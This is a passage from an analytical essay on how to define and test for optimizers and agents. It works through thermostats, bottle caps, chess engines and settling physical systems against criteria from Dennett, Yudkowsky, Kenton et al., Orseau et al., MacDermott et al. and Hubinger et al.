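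The thermostat's sensor registers the falling temperature, but the unit does not use the readings to correct its rule. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly gives thermostats partial credit for feedback, because they sense the effect of their own switching, but none for revision. It classes them as "delegated systems", below the minimum for agents.

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would probably have made it differently if they had known that the heater cools. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a program with rewards as an agent, but generally not the trained program, because its policy no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

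This may be true, but it makes the test much less selective. A manufacturer would make wider caps if bottles had wider necks, so a cap also passes when it is tested together with its manufacturer. In the case of Filan's programmer, this has the same drawback as calling a controller downstream of an optimizer, because every trained controller would pass.

Roman Leventov, in a critique of *Discovering Agents*, thought most readers would find it counterintuitive to treat a system and its creation process as one agent, since people think of agents as physical systems. He also argued that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism or observe it separately, it exists only in the modeller's imagination. This is a problem for livers and reflexes, because nobody can rerun human evolution in a different world. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, responded to a similar concern about practicality. He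 said the main value of these experiments is conceptual, because being able to run them in principle makes informal arguments more precise.

### What counts as a change of policy

A slightly better thermostat could pass the test without its designers' help. It could check every ten minutes whether the room has become colder while it was calling for heat and, if so, reverse its output. With the reversed heater on a freezing day, the room falls from 18 to 17.4 °C before the first check, and an hour later it is back at 17.8 °C. An open window would sometimes make the thermostat reverse by mistake, but it would correct this at a later check. This takes a few extra lines of code, and it would be strange if that code were all that separated a thermostat from an agent.

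One could also say that this thermostat never changes its policy, because "reverse the output if the room moves the wrong way" is a fixed rule. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes this point about adaptation in general. If any change in output counts as adaptation, even the ordinary thermostat adapts, since it heats more when the room is colder. But if only a change in the rule counts, a program that always does the same thing in the same situation never adapts. The paper cites Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

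Ryan Carey made a related objection in the comments on zac_kenton's (2022) post about the paper, also called *Discovering Agents*. The definition works well once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but a physical system doesn't come with this division. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. In his view, the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it.

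Everitt replied that a reflex comes from a "decision" by evolution, just as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He hoped to develop a concept of "proper agents", such as humans, that can adapt without anyone redesigning them. He also pointed out that repeating a situation many times naturally separates out the policy, which is whatever stays the same during one episode and can change between episodes.

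But the tester still has to choose the length of an episode. Suppose the self-correcting thermostat restarts with its original settings every midnight. If an episode lasts ten minutes, the reversal is a change of policy, and the thermostat passes. If an episode lasts a day, the check and the reversal are both part of one policy, which is the same for both heaters, and the thermostat fails. Leventov also thought it dangerous to assume that policies stay fixed during an episode, because people can change their policies in response to a single event.

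Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables determines what counts as a decision or a goal. In their example, a learning program has one component that chooses actions and another that predicts their rewards. A detailed diagram of the program contains two agents, but a coarser diagram contains only one. zac_kenton expected that this kind of simplification would not remove agency altogether, even if it changed the number of agents. Unlike the 2022 abstract, the abstract of a later version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, specifies that the procedure works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

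### Steering without knowing which world

Kosoy would reserve the word "agent" for systems that learn. In her review of Flint's essay, she writes that an agent must be able to steer a whole class of worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. She says this idea underlies all of reinforcement learning theory.

Whether this excludes the thermostat depends on the class of worlds. If the worlds differ only in their weather, the thermostat keeps the room within a few degrees of 20 °C in all of them. It doesn't need to learn anything or be told which world it is in, because the same response to a given temperature works in every one.

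Reversing the heater is a clearer test. Suppose a room is at 5 °C on a freezing day, and the heater may or may not be reversed. To warm the room, the thermostat has to send a positive signal to a normal heater and a negative one to a reversed heater. A thermostat that responds only to the current temperature sends the same signal in both cases, so it can't warm both rooms. To do that, it would need some record of how the room responded to its earlier signals. This makes Kosoy's criterion more precise, because the tester can choose worlds that no fixed reaction can handle.

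The self-correcting thermostat can handle both heaters, so it passes the test for this class of two worlds. Kosoy presumably has much larger classes in mind, but she doesn't say in the review how large they have to be. Deciding which worlds to include and how much each should count raises the same problem as weighting perturbations did.

### A chess program that doesn't adapt

Suppose a chess program searches twenty moves ahead and beats every human player. The website it plays on then changes the rules so that knights move like bishops, and nobody tells the program. It keeps planning for ordinary knights, however many pieces it loses to captures it didn't consider. By the adaptation test it isn't an agent, and by Kosoy's criterion it doesn't learn which world it is in. Either one would give a false negative as a test of optimization, since the program compares millions of positions to find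 the moves most likely to win.

Kenton and colleagues could reply that nobody had informed the program of the change. Their definition depends on what a system would do if it were aware of the change, and they note that it is easy to inform people by talking to them. If the program keeps its rules in a table, someone could edit the entry for knights, and the program would immediately start finding good moves under the new rules. But it isn't clear whether editing the table informs the program or replaces it with a different one. If editing counts as informing, then reversing the sign in the thermostat's rule could also count as informing the thermostat.

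I think there is a real difference between these two edits. The person who edits the table only has to describe how knights now move, and the program works out how to respond, whereas the person who reverses the sign has to work out the right response and install it. But a tester has to know how the program works to see this difference. The distinction also doesn't help with a program that has the rules of chess scattered throughout its code, since it might search just as deeply even though nobody could easily add a new rule to it.

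*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* but adds that a system must be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. As most people would expect, the chess program meets this condition, because it calculates the position that follows each move, and the thermostat does not, because it has no such representation.

Neither Kosoy nor Kenton and colleagues set out to define optimizers. Kosoy could say that the chess program is an optimizer but not an agent, because it doesn't learn. *Selection vs Control* suggests that "optimizer" covers two clusters of things, though it doesn't define either precisely. The chess program seems to belong with selection and the thermostat with control, so a single test may not suit both. But Filan's programmer can't ignore the false negative, because a controller that plans far ahead using a fixed model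 of the world could do a lot of damage, and the adaptation test would generally not count it as an agent.

Both tests need the third level of access because the tester has to find where the target is stored or change what the part's output does. The thermostat passes the retargetability test and the cap fails. The bowl passes if a 2-degree tilt counts as a small change, but fails if "small" is relative to the energy needed to move the ball. All three fail the adaptation test by themselves but pass if the tester includes their designers in the system.

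## Asking whether a mechanical description is simpler

Knowing that a chess program is trying to win makes it easier to predict, even if the program never adapts. But we can predict what a bottle cap will do without mentioning a goal. This difference suggests calling something an optimizer only if describing it in terms of goals helps to predict its behavior and no simpler description would predict it equally well.

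Stockfish, a chess engine that beats every human player, would pass this test. Its opponents can be almost certain that they will lose, but they usually can't tell where it will move next. By contrast, the best way to predict where a ball rolling down a rugged mountain will stop is to follow it from slope to slope, allowing for its momentum, until it gets stuck in a pit. Assuming that the ball wants to reach the foot of the mountain gives the wrong answer, because a ball that wanted that would steer around the pits.

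### Shorter messages

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky treats this as a question of message length. Suppose a sender must give a receiver a full record of some events. If the sender first states what some mind wants and how powerful it is, the receiver can predict part of the record, and the sender can leave that part out. Viewing something as an optimizer is worthwhile only if it shortens the whole message, including the opening statement. Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description that does not mention optimization.

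A coin that lands heads 100 times in a row shows why he needs both conditions. Listing the results takes 100 bits, and "the coin wants to land heads" is much shorter. But "the coin always lands heads" predicts the same results without saying the coin wants anything, so the coin isn't an optimizer.

If the sender doesn't know in advance what the mind wants, they have to use some of the evidence to establish that there is a mind, some to work out its target and some to work out its power. The goal description then has to predict enough of the remaining events to make up for the evidence already used. Yudkowsky expects this when people can disturb a system so much that they can't predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

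### The rule and the goal for each system

The calculations for the bowl, cap, thermostat and Stockfish in this section do not come from a published source. The bowl, cap and thermostat each follow a short mechanical rule, and describing them by a goal instead predicts less or gets something wrong.

| System | Mechanical rule | Goal description | How the predictions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | The ball moves inward at a speed proportional to its distance from the middle | The ball wants to be at the lowest point | From 6 cm, the rule puts the ball at 2.2 cm after one second; the goal gives no times |
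| Cap | Nothing passes through the neck | The cap wants the bottle to be full | After someone removes a spoonful, the rule predicts 495 ml; the goal suggests that the cap will try to replace it |
| Thermostat | The heater adds 0.9 degrees per hour for each degree below 20 °C | The thermostat wants the room at 20 °C | On a freezing day, the rule and the heat loss together predict 18 °C; the goal predicts 20 °C |

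Someone could improve the goal descriptions by adding details, for example that the ball wants to reach the middle and hurries in proportion to its distance from it. This description makes all the right predictions, but only because it is the mechanical rule with a want added, as with the coin.

Message lengths make the comparison more exact. Suppose the sender has to report the temperature of the heated room every hour for a day, to the nearest tenth of a degree, and the receiver already knows the weather and the starting temperature. If any temperature from −10 to 30 °C is possible, listing the readings takes about 208 bits. Suppose it takes 20 bits to say that the thermostat keeps the room within 2 degrees of 20 °C. Each reading then takes 5.4 bits instead of 8.6, and the whole message takes 149 bits. The receiver can also calculate every reading from the thermostat's rule and the room's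 heat loss, so if those take 40 bits to state, the whole message takes 40 bits.

The goal description therefore saves 59 bits compared with a plain list, but the rule saves 109 bits more than that. The goal description gives the shorter message only if there are three readings or fewer. A room heated by the large tank obeys the same equation, so its messages have the same lengths and it fails the test too. The fish trap and the chemical buffer also have short rules.

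Filan's liver has no such rule, but a complicated mechanism isn't enough for the test to accept a goal. The goal also has to predict something. "The liver wants Filan to be rich" predicts nothing about his blood beyond what "the liver keeps him healthy" already predicts. So the test can reject his bank balance as the liver's goal, although it might accept his health.

### Dennett's three stances

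The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a similar idea to explain what it is to have beliefs and desires. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, people use what they know about its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, they assume it will work as designed, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

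Dennett holds that anything people can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. He anticipates the objection that this includes everything. One could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because people already knew it would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, and the bottle cap fails for the same reason.

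Dennett is more lenient with the thermostat, which he calls a degenerate case of an intentional system. Someone with little mechanical aptitude may find it useful to think that the thermostat believes the room is cold, but an engineer doesn't need to. The thermostat's few supposed beliefs aren't clearly about heat either, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the task of buying its own fuel. With each addition, it would suit fewer other uses, and there would be more reason to say that its states were about the room. He sees no single moment at which it begins to represent the world.

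Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who largely agrees with Dennett, wanted a stricter condition. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he allows talk of goals only when it brings together episodes that no single mechanical explanation covers (Bennett, 1993). Suppose a sea animal waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That rule covers every case, so there is no reason to add that the animal wants food. Another animal might find food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These episodes have in common only that the animal could get food by doing something, and did it.

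The thermostat, the bowl and the cap all fail this condition because one rule covers everything each of them does. Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree, but thinks some things don't meet it at all. His condition also has an advantage over a test based on ignorance, because someone who learns the chemistry behind each of the second animal's meals still has no single chemical explanation for all of them. However, it isn't clear what counts as a single explanation. The complete code of a chess program is in a sense one rule, and it seems to differ from the thermostat's rule mainly in being much longer.

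### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between descriptions into a calculation. They consider a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device is a direct rule for choosing the next output from what has happened so far. An agent has a goal and usually chooses the best action for reaching it, with some chance of a mistake. The tester calculates how probable the observed outputs are on average over all the devices considered, weighted by their prior probabilities. This average is M_d, and M_g is the same average for agents. If the two classes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

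P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

One experiment applied this test to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device would react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent would try to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. Even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds favoured an agent by about 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach.

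A triangle that moved at random was classified as a device with 92% probability, although neither class explained its path well and there was no third class. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one, and its classification depended on the prior. If the prior allowed agents to change their goals, the triangle was almost certainly an agent, but if it required each agent to keep the same goal, a device explained the path far better.

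Orseau and colleagues discuss some of Dennett's examples informally. They consider a falling stone better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. They place the thermostat on the "knife edge" between device and agent, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of its weights, even when the network plays without looking ahead. Someone who holds an internal-search definition would consider it a false positive to classify that network as an agent.

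Suppose a simple thermostat can register only "too cold" or "not too cold", and can only turn the heating on or off, so it could follow any of four rules. The tester also considers four possible goals: making the room as hot as possible, making it as cold as possible, keeping it close to the set point, or keeping it far from the set point. Each goal corresponds to a different rule. If all four rules and all four goals are equally likely beforehand, and the record rules out all but the correct rule and goal, the average across the rules and the average across the goals are both 1/4, though this tie is easy to break.

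| What the tester considers | Rules | Goals | Probability that the thermostat is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings and two outputs | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| The same, with four more goals that don't fit | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Three readings (too cold, right, too warm) and three outputs (heat, off, cool) | 27 | 4 | 87% |

The bowl gets the same 87% if the tester records only whether the ground slopes left, right or not at all, and which way the ball moves. But if the record includes exact positions or temperatures, the goal loses its advantage because it doesn't predict them. The cap can do only one thing, so if neither class allows for mistakes, both predict it perfectly and the probability stays at the 50% the tester started with.

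A more general prior doesn't remove the need for such choices. The Solomonoff prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length and ignores how long the program takes to run. A device can then contain a general-purpose planner, so the tester can rewrite any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits to describe the planner. The agent description's advantage can never exceed that number of bits, however much the tester observes. The speed prior also gives less weight to slow programs, so devices are penalized for the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, because their agents aren't penalized for planning. They suggest compensating by, for example, counting each bit of an agent's goal twice. This might give sensible results, but the tester can't determine from the thermostat how large the penalty should be.

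### Comparing goals with chance

A goal can also predict behaviour better than chance without being the best description of it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system on this basis. They start with a utility function and consider every average utility that the system could achieve. For each of these, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system than random choice does. For one decision with n options, it is

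max over π of the average of [log π(action | situation) − log(1/n)],

where the average is over what the system actually does. For several decisions, the terms add up.

If a mouse goes toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it the rest of the time, it scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. A system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect, as with the mouse in a maze without cheese. The score also falls as the goal becomes easier. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in a test on a small grid with a cliff, and found that the best policy's score for that goal fell because more of the alternative policies would have done well.

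The thermostat with three readings and three outputs always chooses the best output for holding the set point, so it gets the maximum score of log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits per decision. If it decides once an hour, it scores 38 bits a day. The simplified ball in the bowl also scores 1.6 bits per step. These scores are high because the measure compares the goal only with random choice, whereas Yudkowsky also requires the goal to describe the system better than the mechanical rule does. By the standard that excludes the coin, the thermostat's 38 bits don't show that it is an optimizer.

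The cap scores zero if it has only one option, because log(1) is zero. But if the tester also lists "let the water out" as an option, the cap scores 1 bit, the same as the perfect mouse. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables matters a lot. For example, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest score for the goal of producing exactly those actions. They avoid this by leaving the system's actions out of the goal, and mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative.

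### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that some restriction is unavoidable. They attribute goals and beliefs together by describing an imaginary environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't see. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of at least one success in that environment. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes, so it doesn't have to resemble the real one.

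The companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For instance, if success is equally likely whatever the system does, all behaviour is optimal. The paper also proves that a system's behaviour can be the only optimal behaviour in some environment exactly when it is deterministic. The proof uses an environment where any departure from what the system actually does makes success permanently impossible. Random behaviour can't be the only optimum, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do just as well.

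Requiring the attributed beliefs to remain consistent as the system receives new information does not exclude trivial attributions, such as those to a thermostat or a bottle cap. If a system is optimal for one imaginary environment, it remains optimal for an updated version of that environment at every later step. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the unusual addition that it is calculated as if the system had not yet succeeded.

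McGregor and colleagues call their result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", and see it as a challenge for tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*. A tester can't identify agents just by checking whether some goal fits their behaviour, because some goal always does. Description length is one answer to this challenge. "The thermostat believes that it will fail unless it follows this rule" has to include the rule, so it is always longer than the rule alone. But then only the penalty for length excludes trivial systems. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework itself doesn't determine which of the permissible attributions is better.

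### Knowing the source code

Filan objects mainly that this kind of criterion fails once someone has the source code and can compute what the system will do. A programmer who has all of a controller's weights already has a mechanical description that predicts its behavior perfectly. Filan was also uncomfortable with using the criterion to exclude the bottle cap. He thinks a system should still count as an optimizer if it optimizes badly in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its code.

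Stockfish shows how this could happen. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so reporting one takes 5.1 bits. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen moves are worth considering. If the receiver knows that Stockfish plays to win and can find those six, each move takes only 2.6 bits, a saving of about 100 bits in a 40-move game. Suppose that the whole program takes 400 million bits to write down and predicts every move exactly. Using it saves the remaining 2.6 bits per move, so the total saving exceeds the program's length after about 155 million moves. By Yudkowsky's conditions, Stockfish would then stop being an optimizer, after nearly four million games.

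One could reply that the program still describes optimization, because it contains instructions for comparing moves by how likely they are to lead to a win. I think this is true, but the tester would then have to recognize optimization in the code, and the definition was supposed to explain how to do that.

Counting the time a prediction takes is more promising. Suppose Stockfish examines ten million positions before a move. Someone working through its code with a pencil, at one position a minute, would need 19 years to find that move, but could predict at once that Stockfish will win. If slow predictions carry a penalty, a description in terms of goals can therefore remain useful even to someone who has the code. The size of the penalty still depends on how fast the observer can calculate.

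Yudkowsky accepts this dependence. He calls his criterion more epistemic than physical and says that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. Garrett Baker considers this a serious defect, objecting in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer". He compares it to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, and doubts that anyone could build an atomic theory on such a definition.

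Altair replies that Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power is relative to a prior by design. Learning about the optimizer makes the outcome less surprising, but doesn't make the system less of an optimizer. Altair adds that optimization is defined as a system's state moving up an ordering, and that optimization power only measures how much of this is happening, as length measures an object. Another commenter is not satisfied, because length seems to belong to the object itself, whereas surprise depends on someone's picture of the world.

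Another reply in the same discussion gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. Someone who becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy will give the robot a higher score, so knowing more doesn't always lower the score. The comparison can also be made by experiment, as in the removal test.

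These are good defences of optimization power, but they don't answer Filan. Learning how the robot works doesn't change what would have happened in an empty room, so the robot's score can stay at 11 bits. But that knowledge provides a mechanical description of the robot, and Yudkowsky also requires that no such description be better. Altair's own definition avoids this problem but includes the ball in the bowl.

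Dennett gives a better answer to the worry that everything depends on the observer. He imagines Martians who can predict the stock market by tracking every particle in it, without thinking of anyone as a buyer or seller. They could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's finger as he orders 500 shares, but they would miss that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that people can choose whether to look for such patterns, but that how well the strategy works is objective.

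I think he is right about this, but the test's result still depends on the tester as well as the system. Once someone has fixed the description language, the record, the precision and the time allowed for calculation, anyone can check which description is shorter. Whether a shelf is within reach is objective in the same way, though it depends on both the shelf and the person. Two testers who make different choices can get different results for the same system without either making a mistake.

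This problem matters less for excluding bottle caps than for judging a trained controller. Almost anyone who wants an exact prediction will prefer the short rules for the cap and the bowl. But if a controller's full list of weights counts as the better description no matter how long it takes to run, no controller passes the test, even one that plans far ahead. Filan points out that he can understand an algorithm completely and still consider it an optimization algorithm. His example is UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs.

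The simplest version of the test needs only the first level of access, because the tester compares descriptions of the whole system's behaviour. The versions by Orseau and colleagues and by MacDermott and colleagues need the second level, because the tester has to mark off a part of the system and list its possible outputs. The bowl, cap and thermostat all fail Yudkowsky's conditions when the record is precise. When the record includes only a few coarse readings and outputs, *Agents and Devices* gives the bowl and thermostat an 87% probability of being agents and leaves the cap at 50%.

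## Inspecting the mechanism for search and a stored objective

In Filan's view, UCB is still an optimization algorithm to someone who understands every line of it. If so, some property of the algorithm itself makes it one, and a tester should be able to find that property by looking inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar options for those that score well on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system meets this definition depends on which algorithm it physically implements, not on its inputs and outputs.

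The bottle cap fails this test because it doesn't run an optimization algorithm. Its designer did, by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same distinction to neural networks that classify images. Training optimizes such a network to make few errors, but the network generally doesn't optimize anything when it labels a picture.

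*Risks from Learned Optimization* grants that an objective can be inferred from the behaviour of almost anything, including a brick, even if that objective is only to do what the thing in fact does. Requiring the system to represent its objective internally prevents a tester from making one up afterwards in this way.

In a later review of his bottle cap post, Filan said it was based on the view that agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system. He said that gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step uphill, is rightly called an optimization algorithm because he can tell from the procedure that each step improves the objective a little. He still knew of no definition that would let people judge a trained controller in the same way, and he didn't think his post had started a fruitful public conversation.

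The internal-search definition refers to the kind of fact that Filan wanted, but it doesn't include a way to recognize a search in a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about systems that optimize for a coherent but unsafe objective, and they define optimization by search because they assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

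### A thermostat that searches

The calculations in this section do not come from a published source, and neither do the sieve, the carved track and the seating problem.

Suppose the room has a simpler thermostat than the one in the model. Every 0.1 hours it checks the temperature and, if the room is below 20 °C, runs a heater that adds 4 degrees per hour. It stores a set point but never works out what would happen if it acted differently, so it isn't an optimizer under the internal-search definition.

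Another thermostat has the same heater but decides by searching. Every 0.1 hours it predicts the room's temperature 0.1 hours later, once with the heater off and once with it on, and picks whichever prediction is nearer to 20 °C. If the room is at T and it is 0 °C outside, the predictions are

0.99T with the heater off, and 0.99T + 0.4 with the heater on.

They are equally far from 20 °C when their midpoint is 20 °C. Then 0.99T + 0.2 = 20, so T is exactly 20 °C. The searching thermostat therefore runs the heater when T is below 20 °C, as the plain one does, and on a freezing day the two produce identical records.

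If it is 10 °C outside and the searching thermostat has an outdoor sensor, both of its predictions rise by 0.1 °C and it switches at 19.9 °C. The plain thermostat still switches at 20 °C. When the room is at 19.95 °C, they now do different things:

| Outdoor temperature | Prediction, heater off | Prediction, heater on | Searching thermostat | Plain thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 19.75 °C | 20.15 °C | On | On |
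| 10 °C | 19.85 °C | 20.25 °C | Off | On |

The internal-search definition can therefore distinguish two devices that have the same outcomes. A tester who suspects a difference can sometimes also reveal it without inspecting the mechanism. For example, warming the outdoor sensor to 10 °C on a freezing day moves the searching thermostat's switching point to 19.9 °C.

But this shows only that the switching depends on the outdoor temperature, which doesn't require a search. A thermostat could simply run its heater whenever the room is below

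(20 − 0.5h − 0.01T_out) / 0.99,

where h is the heater's effect in 0.1 hours, or 0.4 °C. This formula gives the same switching point as the search in any weather.

To tell these two thermostats apart, the tester could replace the heater with a unit that cools the room by 0.4 °C in 0.1 hours, and change the stored value of h to −0.4 in both. On a freezing day, the searching thermostat runs the new unit only above 20.4 °C. The formula thermostat runs it below 20.4 °C and makes a cold room colder, because whoever derived the formula assumed that h was positive. Even this test isn't conclusive, since a designer who foresaw the change could have added a second formula for negative values. A reviewer of *Selection vs Control* made the more general point that a robot built with one mental strategy can emulate a robot built with another, so it is hard to know what anyone can infer about behaviour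 from structure.

### How little counts as a search

The searching thermostat technically meets the definition of an optimizer. It searches over two options, scores each by how close it comes to 20 °C, and picks the better one. Few people would consider it any more worrying than the plain thermostat. The definition sets no minimum size for a search, so adding a few lines of code to a plain thermostat is enough to make it an optimizer.

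The plain thermostat also has two options and a stored set point, but it doesn't score the options. It compares the room's temperature with the set point, and its designer has already connected each result to an output. Another reviewer of *Selection vs Control* makes a similar point, that a thermostat doesn't necessarily contain a model of the temperature a few minutes ahead. The difference is visible in the code, because only the searching thermostat calculates 0.99T + 0.4.

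The line is harder to draw for objects without code. *Selection vs Control*, which Abram Demski wrote partly in response to the internal-search definition, gives a filter as the most basic kind of selection. A filter accepts some things and rejects others, but has little power because it makes only one pass. A kitchen sieve is as rigid as a bottle cap, yet it tests every grain of flour against a built-in criterion, the width of its holes. Hubinger and colleagues could reply that a hole doesn't represent anything, but they would then have to explain why the number 20 in a thermostat's memory does.

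Demski's main complaint is that the internal-search definition excludes too much. He distinguishes selection, in which a process can try many options and only the final choice matters, from control, in which a device such as a heat-seeking missile gets a single path and every decision along the way counts. The definition covers only selection, so it leaves out plants, which achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings but have no apparent stored target.

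Hubinger and colleagues' definition probably leaves out guided missiles as well. A missile can have a simple model of where its target is, but Demski suspects it steers by explicit formulae. He isn't sure how real missiles work, but one built this way would have no goal in their sense, however reliably it hit its targets. Chess programs count as optimizers because they search through moves, but Demski thinks things become "agent-like" somewhere before they can search like this.

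### Solving without trying options

A missile that follows a formula doesn't need to search because somebody has already solved the steering problem. The same could be true of the original thermostat, whose heater adds 0.9 degrees per hour for each degree of shortfall. Suppose that it is 20 °C outside, and that an engineer wants to minimize the total over time of

0.99(T − 20)² + u²,

where u is the rate at which the unit heats or cools the room, in degrees per hour. The first term penalizes discomfort and the second penalizes heavy use of the unit. Standard control theory gives the best rule as u = K(20 − T), with

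K = √(0.1² + 0.99) − 0.1 = 0.9.

This is the original thermostat. No other rule does better on this objective, but the device contains neither the objective nor a search, because the engineer did the optimizing and installed only the resulting rule.

A commenter on Demski's post argued that this is the normal relationship between search and control. To heat a hot tub from 60 °F to 102 °F, someone could try many patterns of switching the heater on and off, but none would work better than leaving it on until the water is warm enough. In the commenter's view, people search only when they haven't worked out the right rule. Demski thought this went too far, because search works best when someone has a good model of the situation, as in chess, where the rules are perfectly known.

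A program can also solve for the optimum itself. In a comment on Flint's essay, a reader described one that works out a function's slope by algebra and solves for the point where the slope is zero. Given 3x² − 12x + 7, it would find the slope 6x − 12, set this to zero and return x = 2, without trying other values of x and comparing the results. The reader meant this as an objection to Flint's definition, which requires a system to move from an initial state to a final one over time, because the problem of finding a function's lowest point doesn't involve time. The example is equally an objection to the internal-search definition, because the program has an explicit objective and always finds the optimum without going through any options.

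Flint agreed that people would normally call this optimization and that his own definition doesn't quite match that usage. He added that such methods are rare in practice. Even the quadratic formula needs a square root, which computers usually find by repeated approximation. But the example above needs only a division, so it remains a false negative for a definition that requires search.

The definition could instead require only that the system use a stored objective to work out what to do. This would include the algebraic program and probably the missile, but it might also include the plain thermostat, which uses its stored set point every time it checks the room. Anyone who proposes this looser definition has to explain why solving an equation is enough but comparing two numbers isn't.

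### Settling as a way of computing

Flint's program for the square root of two is an even harder case, because it works much like a ball in a bowl. The code in *The ground of optimization* includes a line that calculates the objective, (x² − 2)², but nothing else in the program uses the result, so deleting that line wouldn't change any of the guesses. The program calculates the slope separately and moves x downhill by a thousandth of the slope. Starting from 1, it takes about 1,300 steps and never compares one guess with another.

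The model ball also moves at a speed proportional to the slope beneath it. Suppose someone carves a shallow track whose height is proportional to (x² − 2)², with 10 cm for each unit of x, and releases the ball at the 10 cm mark. It comes to rest at 14.1 cm, so anyone can read the square root of two off the scale.

Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights for better ones. Many of these algorithms move down a slope, as Flint's program does. If that is a search, then so is the ball's motion along the track. The ball's objective is even easier to find than the program's, because the height of the track at each point is the value of the objective there.

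Engineers build computers on the same principle. A Hopfield network consists of units that each take the value +1 or −1, and the connections between them define an energy for every combination of values. The units update one at a time, each taking the value that gives the lower energy, until no single update would lower it further. An Ising machine does something similar with coupled physical parts, such as electronic oscillators or pulses of light, that tend toward low-energy states.

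As an example, suppose a host has to seat four guests, A, B, C and D, at two tables, and every pair has quarrelled except B and D. Let s be +1 for a guest at the first table and −1 for a guest at the second. The energy is

E = Σ sᵢsⱼ, added up over the five quarrelling pairs,

so each pair at the same table adds 1 and each separated pair subtracts 1. If everyone starts at the first table, the energy is 5. Moving A lowers it to −1. B now has one enemy at each table and stays put. Moving C lowers the energy to −3, which is the minimum, with B and D at the first table and A and C at the second.

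The process can also get stuck, like a ball in a pit. If B starts alone at the second table and A moves first, A joins B there, and then no single move lowers the energy below −1, although a better arrangement exists.

An engineer could solve this problem with four oscillators, coupling the two for each quarrelling pair so that they push each other to swing in opposite directions. The engineer then waits for the oscillators to settle and checks which ones are in step. The oscillators follow physical laws just as the ball in the bowl does, which raises the question of why they are a computer and the bowl is not.

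One answer is that somebody chose the couplings to represent a problem and reads the final state as a solution. The carved track would then be a computer, but a groove of the same shape that water wore into a rock would not. This is a reasonable account of what people use for computing. But if it also determines what optimizes, then whether a system optimizes depends on its user. That is incompatible with Filan's view that agency is a mechanical fact.

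Flexibility also doesn't distinguish the oscillators from a bowl. The engineer can give the oscillators a new problem by changing the couplings, but a bowl of wet clay can also be reshaped, and a chip that can run only Flint's program is as inflexible as a bowl with a fixed shape.

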